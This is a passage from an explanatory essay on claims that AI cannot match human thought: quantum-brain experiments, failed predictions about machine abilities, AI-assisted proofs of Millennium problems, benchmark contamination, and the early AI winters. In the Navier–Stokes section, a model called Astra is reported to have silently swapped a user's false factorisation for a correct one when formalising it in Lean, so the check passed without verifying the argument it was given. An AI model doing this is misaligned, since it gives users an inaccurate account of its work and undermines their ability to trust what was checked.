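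After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose this reflex (95% confidence interval: 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight rats took longer. When the researchers left out eight outlying measurements, the interval fell to 13 to 43 seconds, a smaller but still statistically significant effect.

The main weakness is that every rat had its undrugged sessions first, and rats can build up a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between early and late sessions, though over about 70 days instead of about three weeks. After a 41-day break, these rats slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as the drugged rats after their injection. At that rate, they would slow by 72 seconds over the 16 days that Khan and colleagues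 used in their estimate. The two groups differed in age, weight and schedule, so the match may be a coincidence. A group of undrugged rats on the same schedule would have been a much better comparison.

Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study in mice, using other drugs that act on microtubules, broadly replicated the result. The drugs may therefore have a real effect, though not necessarily a quantum one. Khan and colleagues accept that anaesthetics might disrupt the transport of materials along microtubules, weakening signals between neurons. Anaesthetics can also destabilise microtubules by chemically altering tau, a protein that binds to them, according to *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia*.

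Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, and Arjan Singh Puniani argue that microtubules could be the main target of inhaled anaesthetics. These gases differ greatly in chemistry, yet their strength closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil. Half an effective dose of isoflurane plus half an effective dose of cyclopropane also works as a full dose, although isoflurane acts much more strongly than cyclopropane on GABA receptors, which dampen neurons' activity. Wiest and Puniani think a single shared target explains this better than a mixture of targets, and cite modelling in which binding to tubulin predicts the gases' strength. They accept that GABA receptors also contribute, since mice with non-functional ones are somewhat resistant to isoflurane.

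Even if anaesthetics act mainly on microtubules, that would not show that microtubules do the brain's thinking, just as the fact that cutting the power stops a computer does not show that the power supply does the computing.

### Xenon isotopes

A study of xenon provides more direct evidence that a quantum property can affect anaesthesia. Xenon atoms come in several isotopes, which have the same electrons but different numbers of neutrons. Some isotopes have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus slightly magnetic. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues gave four isotopes to four groups of mice. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* lists the concentrations at which half the mice could no longer turn over:

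| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105 ± 7% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72 ± 5% |

The percentages are relative to normal atmospheric pressure, so 105% means slightly more than one atmosphere of xenon. The isotopes with spin were about 30% less potent. Mass is unlikely to explain this difference, because xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ by less than 1% in mass but by 29 percentage points in the concentration needed. Xenon-132 and xenon-134 differ by twice as much in mass and are almost equally potent.

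*Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* describes the result as suggestive but in need of confirmation. If confirmed, it would support the first claim and part of the third, since a quantum property would be influencing whether an animal is conscious. It would not show that microtubules are involved. *Magnetic field effects in biology* explains that xenon blocks NMDA receptors, which respond to the signalling chemical glutamate.

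One proposed explanation involves radical pairs, two molecules or parts of molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The relation between the two electrons' spins affects which chemical products can form, and a nearby nuclear spin can change that relation. Xenon with nuclear spin might therefore alter the outcome of a chemical reaction. This would be a quantum effect, but it would not require coherence across many neurons.

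### Fisher's proposal about phosphorus

The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed in 2015 that the brain might process quantum information in the nuclear spins of phosphorus. He suggested that Posner molecules, which are clusters of nine calcium ions and six phosphate groups, could protect these spins. In theory, a cluster's symmetry and rigidity could shield its six phosphorus spins for seconds, minutes or longer. The spins in one cluster could also be entangled with those in another, so that measurements on the two would be correlated in a way that separate descriptions of each cannot reproduce. If two entangled clusters ended up in different neurons, they might release their calcium together and make both neurons send signals at the same time.

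Ma and Wang find the evidence mixed. Later calculations suggest that real clusters may be less symmetrical than Fisher assumed, and that magnetic interactions inside them could destroy entanglement much sooner. Nobody has directly observed entangled spins in identified Posner molecules, in a test tube or an animal.

A 2020 experiment tested Fisher's proposal with calcium isotopes. Researchers injected a calcium-binding chemical into the brains of mice, which deepened anaesthesia, and adding calcium reversed the effect. Calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, which has none. Fisher's proposal suggests the two should have differed, so the result counts against it, although the experiment did not measure the phosphorus spins themselves.

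Lithium isotopes have different effects on animal behaviour, as Fisher's proposal predicts. But lithium-7 is about 17% heavier than lithium-6, so mass is a much more plausible explanation here than it is for xenon. One test-tube study found that the two isotopes have slightly different effects on how calcium phosphate forms, and attributed this to a mass-related effect.

### Claims about living neurons and brains

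Wiest and Puniani rely heavily on two lines of research that go beyond purified proteins. In one, Anirban Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that stimulating microtubules in cultured neurons at particular frequencies changes the timing of the neurons' firing, and that the effect spans several neurons. Ma and Wang consider this important support for a role for microtubules, but say other laboratories still need to show that the effects are stable and reproducible. Even if they are, a vibration can influence a neuron without being in a quantum superposition.

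In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez reported MRI signals from people's brains that rose and fell with the heartbeat. They had designed the scan to suppress ordinary signals, and interpreted what remained as a sign of entanglement. The signal weakened when people fell asleep, and a related measure correlated with short-term memory. Wiest and Puniani call this direct evidence of an entangled state in the living brain. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce similar signals, and that small changes to the scan settings could create or remove them. Ma and Wang, writing in April 2026, knew of no independent, peer-reviewed replication. Until the result is replicated, it is weak support for such a large claim.

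### The test at Gran Sasso

Orch OR also needs gravity to cause collapse, because Penrose places the non-computable part of thought in that collapse. Physicists can test some versions of this idea without studying brains. In Lajos Diósi's version, collapse gives particles random kicks, which should make charged particles emit faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where a mountain blocks most cosmic rays. In 2021, they reported none beyond what they could attribute to other sources.

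This ruled out the simplest version of Diósi's model. The model can survive if each particle's mass is treated as spread over at least about 5 × 10^-11 metres, roughly 20,000 times the radius of a carbon nucleus. That matters for Orch OR because Wiest and Puniani give the gravitational energy of one displaced carbon atom as approximately:

E ≈ G m² / a

G is the gravitational constant, m is the atom's mass, and a is the radius of its nucleus. With this formula, about 10^9 tubulins produce a collapse after half a second. If a is 20,000 times larger, E is 20,000 times smaller, and the same collapse needs about 2 × 10^13 tubulins. On their assumptions about how much tubulin takes part, the superposition would have to extend over 20 million neurons instead of 1,000.

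The experiment does not refute Penrose's own proposal, which does not require random kicks or radiation. Wiest and Puniani add that if future experiments rule out his scheme, supporters of Orch OR could adopt another theory of collapse. This makes Orch OR harder to refute, but the replacement theory might not contain anything non-computable.

### Whether a machine could do the same

These experiments measure how much light comes out, how long a state lasts or how quickly an animal loses consciousness. None of them tests the fourth claim, because none measures how a collapse selects its outcome.

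Even if the proposed effects are all real, they could still be computable, and some would be easy to simulate on a conventional computer. A radical pair with one spin-1/2 nucleus has three spins, so describing its spin state takes 2^3 = 8 numbers. Two Posner molecules together have 12 phosphorus spins, so describing their spin state takes 2^12 = 4,096 numbers. Simulation on conventional chips would require too much computation only if far more spins, perhaps thousands, were entangled at once.

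If quantum effects in the brain proved an obstacle to AI on conventional computers, quantum hardware might overcome it, since it can represent quantum states directly. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the spiral structure of microtubules might correct errors much as quantum computers do. If they are right, engineers could try to copy the method. Campero and colleagues note that whether such a machine would count as digital depends on how "digital" is defined. Companies that had built their AI systems around conventional chips might need very different equipment.

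Even Wiest and Puniani's account gives little reason to expect a barrier to AI in principle. In their model, microtubules help the brain choose interpretations and actions through a calculation that follows the standard equations of quantum mechanics, and the unpredictable part is ordinary quantum chance. A large enough quantum computer could perform the same calculation and produce the same kind of randomness.

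The brain might also use quantum effects to produce consciousness but not intelligence. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate in principle, although they think the features associated with each overlap considerably. The anaesthesia experiments cannot separate effects on consciousness from effects on intelligence, because a rat that loses consciousness also stops solving problems.

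## What became of earlier claims about what machines could not do

Critics of AI have often named particular things that machines would fail at, and some of these predictions are now old enough to check.

### Chess

Herbert Simon, who took part in the Dartmouth workshop, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out that a well-known program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a chess program written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and had not predicted what later ones could do.

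That is true of Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess, but his argument went further. He thought that strong players rely on "fringe consciousness", and that programs which count out moves would face too many possibilities to work through. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Dreyfus then said that brute calculation can work in chess because it is a closed world, which daily life is not. He was wrong about what strong chess requires, but the match did not test his view of daily life.

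Penrose also used chess. In *Shadows of the Mind* he printed a position that White could draw by leaving a wall of pawns intact. The program Deep Thought captured a rook instead, which opened the wall and ruined its position. In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a similar puzzle. White has a king and four pawns against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. The institute said that a chess computer would rate Black as winning, while a person would soon see the draw.

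Chess programs did rate Black as far ahead, because they gave too much weight to the extra pieces. This was a weakness in how they scored positions, not a limit on what is computable. While White follows the plan, only White's king and the three bishops can move, so fewer than 200,000 positions can arise. A computer can check them all in seconds and confirm that Black never breaks through.

### Marcus's wall

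Marcus published his best-known prediction in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "may already be running into scaling limits", and cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 gained little in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. When he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. He also cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a program built on explicit symbols outscored the best neural networks by three to one.

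Marcus's argument failed as a forecast of an early halt. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which did much better at reasoning and common sense. But Marcus had hedged with "may" and "perhaps", and his claims about unreliability and the need for symbols have held up better. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that newer models had improved partly because they could run ordinary code. He has a point, since the strongest recent results in mathematics rely on a symbolic proof checker.

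Marcus's 2022 essay also describes a prediction that overestimated machines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because machines would obviously do better within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, no radiologist had lost their job to a machine.

### The ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that LLMs mostly reuse patterns from their training and cannot adapt to new problems. In mid-2024, GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the puzzles on its own. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump,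 but said o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, when leading models scored below 5%. Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, while the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

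The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The lower score comes from a standard harness that is the same for every company's models, so it is the fairer comparison with other models and with the 0.5%. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what information the model has available during a long game. It is more relevant to a customer, who can use whatever software works best. By either score, a gap that looked like a missing ability in March had mostly closed within six months. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

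### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score in July 2025 was about 5%, when the set had 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it released a new version with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September, Astra scored 97.6% on this version. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test exhausted.

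### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. According to The Week's *Proof*, the mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that these Millennium Prize Problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". Penrose's claim that mathematical insight cannot be computed also suggests that machines would struggle with them.

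One of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it gives zero). These zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others lie on a single line. By 2021 mathematicians had checked trillions of these by computer, but checking individual zeros cannot prove a claim about infinitely many.

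On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top, so people still have to check that the statement is the right one. Alpöge had used an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that his code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people ran the code successfully, and several checkers written in different programming languages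 accepted the result, so a bug in any one checker is unlikely to matter.

Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Connes's prediction has failed even though a person took part, because mathematicians would probably have called Claude's steps insight if a colleague had supplied them.

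### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can blow up, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean took another 17. In the proof, an outside force pushes the fluid, which the official problem allows.

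Lean's acceptance of the formal proof has persuaded even critics that the theorem is true. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that the two do not match. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and reaches a weaker result by a different method. Another estimate also differs in content and method.

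To show how this can happen, they gave Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. The code passed, but Lean had verified the theorem, not the user's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

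The status of the Navier-Stokes problem was still unsettled in early December. In September the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, adds that people have not verified the Navier-Stokes solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, have since claimed a blowup without any outside force. But in late November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that they had not released a numerical data file needed to check a key step.

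On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). As of early December, no independent group appears to have reported checking the whole collection, so the number of manuscripts is still weak evidence of what the model can do.

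### The sceptics' answer

The sceptics Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising benchmark scores mostly reflect how well companies have prepared their models for the tests.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the problems and answers were on the internet when the models were trained.

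Flawed problems lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it. About 82 of the 500 problems in the full test are flawed. If correct solutions fail on all of them, a model that has not seen the answers can score at most about 84%. A score well above that would suggest that the model had seen them.

When SWE-bench Pro came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gap is partly because the new tasks are longer and harder. Scores have since risen, and in February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8% on the public part of the test.

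Other kinds of test have problems too. Some commercial models could guess the hidden wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such leaks in every case. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having visitors choose between two anonymous answers, but some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Models used to grade answers tend to favour long ones and those with impressive-looking citations. Landgrebe and Smith attribute all these problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

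They add that AI-written code often doesn't fit the design of the larger system, and they blame this for outages at Amazon in March 2026. METR's study of AI-written fixes supports the general point.

### Which results the answer covers

This reply seriously weakens the evidence from SWE-bench Verified, multiple-choice tests and chat leaderboards. It partly applies to FrontierMath, because OpenAI funded the collection and has seen many of its problems. It also partly applies to ARC-AGI-3. The games used for scoring are not public, so they are difficult to memorise, but a company can still train a model on similar games. Such training could explain some of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

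The objection that a model memorised the answers or was tuned to the test does not apply to the Riemann proof. Nobody had solved the problem before, so there was no solution to memorise, and a model tuned to the test would still have had to prove the theorem.

The Navier–Stokes case is less clear-cut. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. Willison (2026) quotes him in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* as saying he got no answer. His question raises the contamination objection again, this time about unpublished research. OpenAI later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from the drafts, including through training. Outsiders cannot check this. Even if the drafts did help, turning them into a complete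 proof would still have been a considerable achievement.

None of these proofs shows that AI is reliable. A model may produce thousands of wrong arguments before it finds one that Lean accepts, and the wrong ones do no harm. Most jobs have no equivalent of Lean, so AI's success in mathematics is compatible with Marcus's complaint that nobody can trust an LLM to work unsupervised.

### Claims that still stand

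That complaint is probably the strongest surviving claim about present AI. METR's study supports it, as do a leading model's errors with analogue clocks. Sutton's claim that LLMs do not keep learning on the job also still holds for the standard models that companies sell.

AI has also yet to solve half of one Millennium problem in mathematics. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half, that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, though they said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The second half, the "mass gap", is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist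 Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". He notes that the proof of the first half built on techniques from the 1980s and thinks that the second has nothing comparable to build on. People have not solved the second half either, so it does not yet show a difference between what people and machines can do.

AI has also done better at proving theorems than at explaining them. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute expects the path from the Riemann proof to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October complained that AI companies were flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers. It is too early to call this a limit of AI, because the companies have put more effort into finding proofs than into making them readable.

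Bastounis and colleagues have added a new claim of impossibility, arguing that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, even harder than deciding whether programs stop, because someone has to resolve the prose's ambiguities. Like the other worst-case results, this one covers every text that anyone could write, so a computer may still manage the papers that mathematicians actually write. The result also gives no reason to think that people can do the general task.

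### What the record can prove

The many famous failures among these predictions don't show that the next one will fail too, because people are more likely to remember predictions that failed. Suppose critics have made 100 predictions and 30 have failed. If people remember 80% of the failures and 10% of the rest, they remember 24 failures and 7 others, so 77% of the predictions they know about have failed. People rarely mention Turing's proof of what programs cannot decide, for example, which has held for ninety years.

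The wording of a prediction also affects whether it can be shown to be right or wrong. A claim that no machine will ever do something can be refuted at any time, but it can't be confirmed, because a machine might still do it later. A list of such claims therefore contains only failures and open cases, however good the critics' judgement. Optimists such as Simon and Hinton usually give a date, so their failures are easier to establish.

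Dreyfus, Chollet and Connes each pointed to a task that seemed to need something computers lacked, and computers later did it. This is a good reason to doubt similar arguments, at least when their only support is that present systems fail at a task.

Gödel's theorem is different because, strictly, it implies nothing about the outcome of any finite test, as Maudlin's objection to Penrose implies. Even the Riemann proof is no counterexample to Lucas, who claimed only that each consistent machine has some sentence of its own that it cannot prove. Nobody has tested Claude on that. A program that wrote out every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although it would take absurdly long. Gödel's second theorem does affect the checking of the Riemann proof. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they never accept a false result, but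 that proof assumes set theory, and the mathematicians who trust the result have to assume something similar.

Penrose expected more than the theorem implies. He thought a computer of practical size would lack real mathematical understanding and that the lack would be noticeable. In a 2025 interview he still maintained that AI systems understand nothing. Alpöge says he does not yet understand the parts that Claude supplied, which counts against a reply Penrose could make, that Claude searched while Alpöge understood.

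## What caused the earlier AI winters

Herbert Simon declared in 1960 that machines would be technically capable of doing any job in any organisation in "much less than 25 years", as Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). Funders paid for AI partly because of promises like this one, and between 1966 and the early 1990s they cut its funding several times. Critics could usually point to something AI had failed to do, but politics and cheaper alternatives also contributed to the cuts, and historians disagree about how much.

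### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate simple Russian sentences. It produced readable results such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." The aim was to turn Soviet scientific papers into English that read as if an American scientist had written it. The US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over about ten years.

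The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for machine translation research, and in 1964 they had a committee of outside experts, known as ALPAC, examine it. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. After eight years, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, which made it slower and more expensive than ordinary human translation.

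The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Another turned the cells of various tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for both cell and cage, and another for both tissue and fabric. A program has to use the context to choose the right meaning. Victor Yngve of MIT called this a "semantic barrier" and said that machines would translate adequately only when they could understand the text.

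Human translators were also cheap. The US Air Force's human-corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33. A government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, far cheaper even allowing for the extra words English needs, and experts judged its text better. It had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. ALPAC said its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need for machine translation.

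The committee wanted research on language to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which was more than the average of $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation. But according to *Communications of the ACM*, American funding for machine translation dried up after the report. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions had projects in the field. Hutchins (1996) points out that most of the funded research on language processing had in practice been full-scale machine translation, so little other work was left to sustain the wider field.

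Around 1990, IBM researchers began building translation systems that learned from large collections of text in two languages. Google opened a free translation service based on this approach in 2006 and switched to neural networks in 2016. These networks use the surrounding words to tell whether a word means "cell" or "cage". Yngve was right that programs needed more than a dictionary and a grammar, but they learned the rest from data. Useful translation did not require settling whether the programs understand.

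### What a single-layer perceptron cannot do

The US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Eleven years later, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* proved that perceptrons could not do some very simple tasks.

One of them is "exclusive or", the task of recognising when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single-layer perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, so it would have to meet four requirements:

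| x₁ | x₂ | Should it fire? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

The first three rows together imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, but the last row requires it to be at most θ, so no amount of training will find suitable weights.

Two extra neurons between the inputs and the output remove the limit. Neuron A fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means that at least one input is on. Neuron B fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means that both are. The output neuron fires if A − B > 0.5:

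| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These weights are easy to choose by hand, but a useful network has thousands or more and has to learn them. Rosenblatt's training rule compared the output with the right answer and adjusted the weights to reduce the mistake. It could not train neurons like A and B, because it had no right answers to compare their outputs with. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the network's output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the final error. This requires each neuron's output to change gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

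Minsky and Papert's proof was correct, but their guess that research on networks with more layers would be sterile turned out to be wrong.

Senator writes that researchers largely abandoned perceptrons after the book came out. It is unclear how much money the field lost as a result. The loss fell on one branch of AI, and a rival branch, which built programs that manipulate symbols according to rules, was ready to take its place. Minsky, Simon, Allen Newell and John McCarthy, who between them founded the three leading American AI laboratories, all preferred the symbolic approach. According to the Communications of the ACM column on the 1980s boom, the most widely used AI textbook of the late 1970s never mentioned neural networks, although its author specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Neural networks now dominate both subjects, following what Senator calls a major breakthrough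 in computer vision in 2012.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. He spent two months on his survey, which opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) and is followed by responses from other scientists. Respected researchers had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill compared such predictions with the record of the previous 25 years and found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised.

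He gave one general reason, which was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in possibilities that had defeated early planning programs. Faster computers help much less than better guidance about which actions to consider, as these figures for a 20-step plan show:

| Actions considered at each step | Possible plans | Time at a million plans a second |
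|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 3 years |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 58 minutes |
| 2 | 1.05 × 10^6 | 1 second |

Lighthill knew about this remedy. He praised DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of chemical compounds, because its designers had given it extensive, detailed chemical knowledge. But he considered the need for such knowledge a serious setback for AI's larger ambitions, since people had to supply it. Programs have since learned to guide their own searches. In 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players using neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering. Such programs avoid most of the combinatorial explosion on particular problems, but nobody has found a fast method that works on every problem.

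Lighthill supported automation for specific practical purposes and computer models of the brain. He objected to "building robots", his name for the work that was supposed to join the two into one science of machine intelligence. He also thought AI was achieving less than ordinary engineering. A British company had used conventional control technology to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had satisfied regulators that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He wrote that computer recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", though banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques 23 years later.

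McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, observed that Lighthill refers to many authors but to no specific papers. Sources also disagree about why the council wanted the survey. An introduction to the online edition says the aim was an unbiased view of the field. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, says the council wanted to justify withdrawing its money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Both accounts could be partly true, since Lighthill, as an outsider, could have reached his own conclusions even if the council hoped for a particular one.

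*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, says that the council cut AI funding after the report and that British AI took ten years to recover. The recovery came in 1983, when the government launched a computing programme called Alvey because Japan had announced an ambitious computing project. By then researchers had learned to avoid the explosion in narrow fields, but nobody had solved the general problem.

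### American defence cuts and the case against a first winter

In the 1960s, most American money for AI came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA. It gave large sums to a few laboratories, mainly at MIT and Stanford, without holding a formal competition or requiring them to commit to particular results. According to Communications of the ACM, Congress barred the agency in 1973 from funding work not directly related to military needs. After years of war in Vietnam, legislators worried that the military had too much power over university research.

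Phillips adds that the agency began to fund specific projects instead of whole institutions, and that its spending on AI was falling by the late 1970s because little of the research had a clear military use. It is unclear how much money American AI lost.

Senator gives the usual account, in which these events belong to a first AI winter that lasted from the mid-1970s to 1980. In his version, the underlying cause was technical, because programs based on logic could not cope with the size and richness of real problems. Haigh's case against a first winter rests on several measures of growth:

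- Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, growing by about 23% a year. In the four years before the Lighthill report it had doubled, which is about 19% a year.
- The whole ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one member in eleven belonged to the AI group.
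- Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.
- The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the 1970s. Its use had stalled in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

Haigh also explains why people remember a winter. The cuts were worst at the famous laboratories, whose researchers later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many universities that had never received much Pentagon money.

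These figures measure interest rather than funding, and the AI group included people from other fields who only thought AI might be relevant to their work. Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered, and says it is unclear whether the Lighthill report set off an international collapse in funding. If a winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest, Britain came closest to one in the 1970s, when its researchers lost both money and the confidence of the academic establishment. In the United States, the evidence suggests that a few laboratories suffered painful cuts while the field as a whole grew.

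### Why expert systems failed commercially

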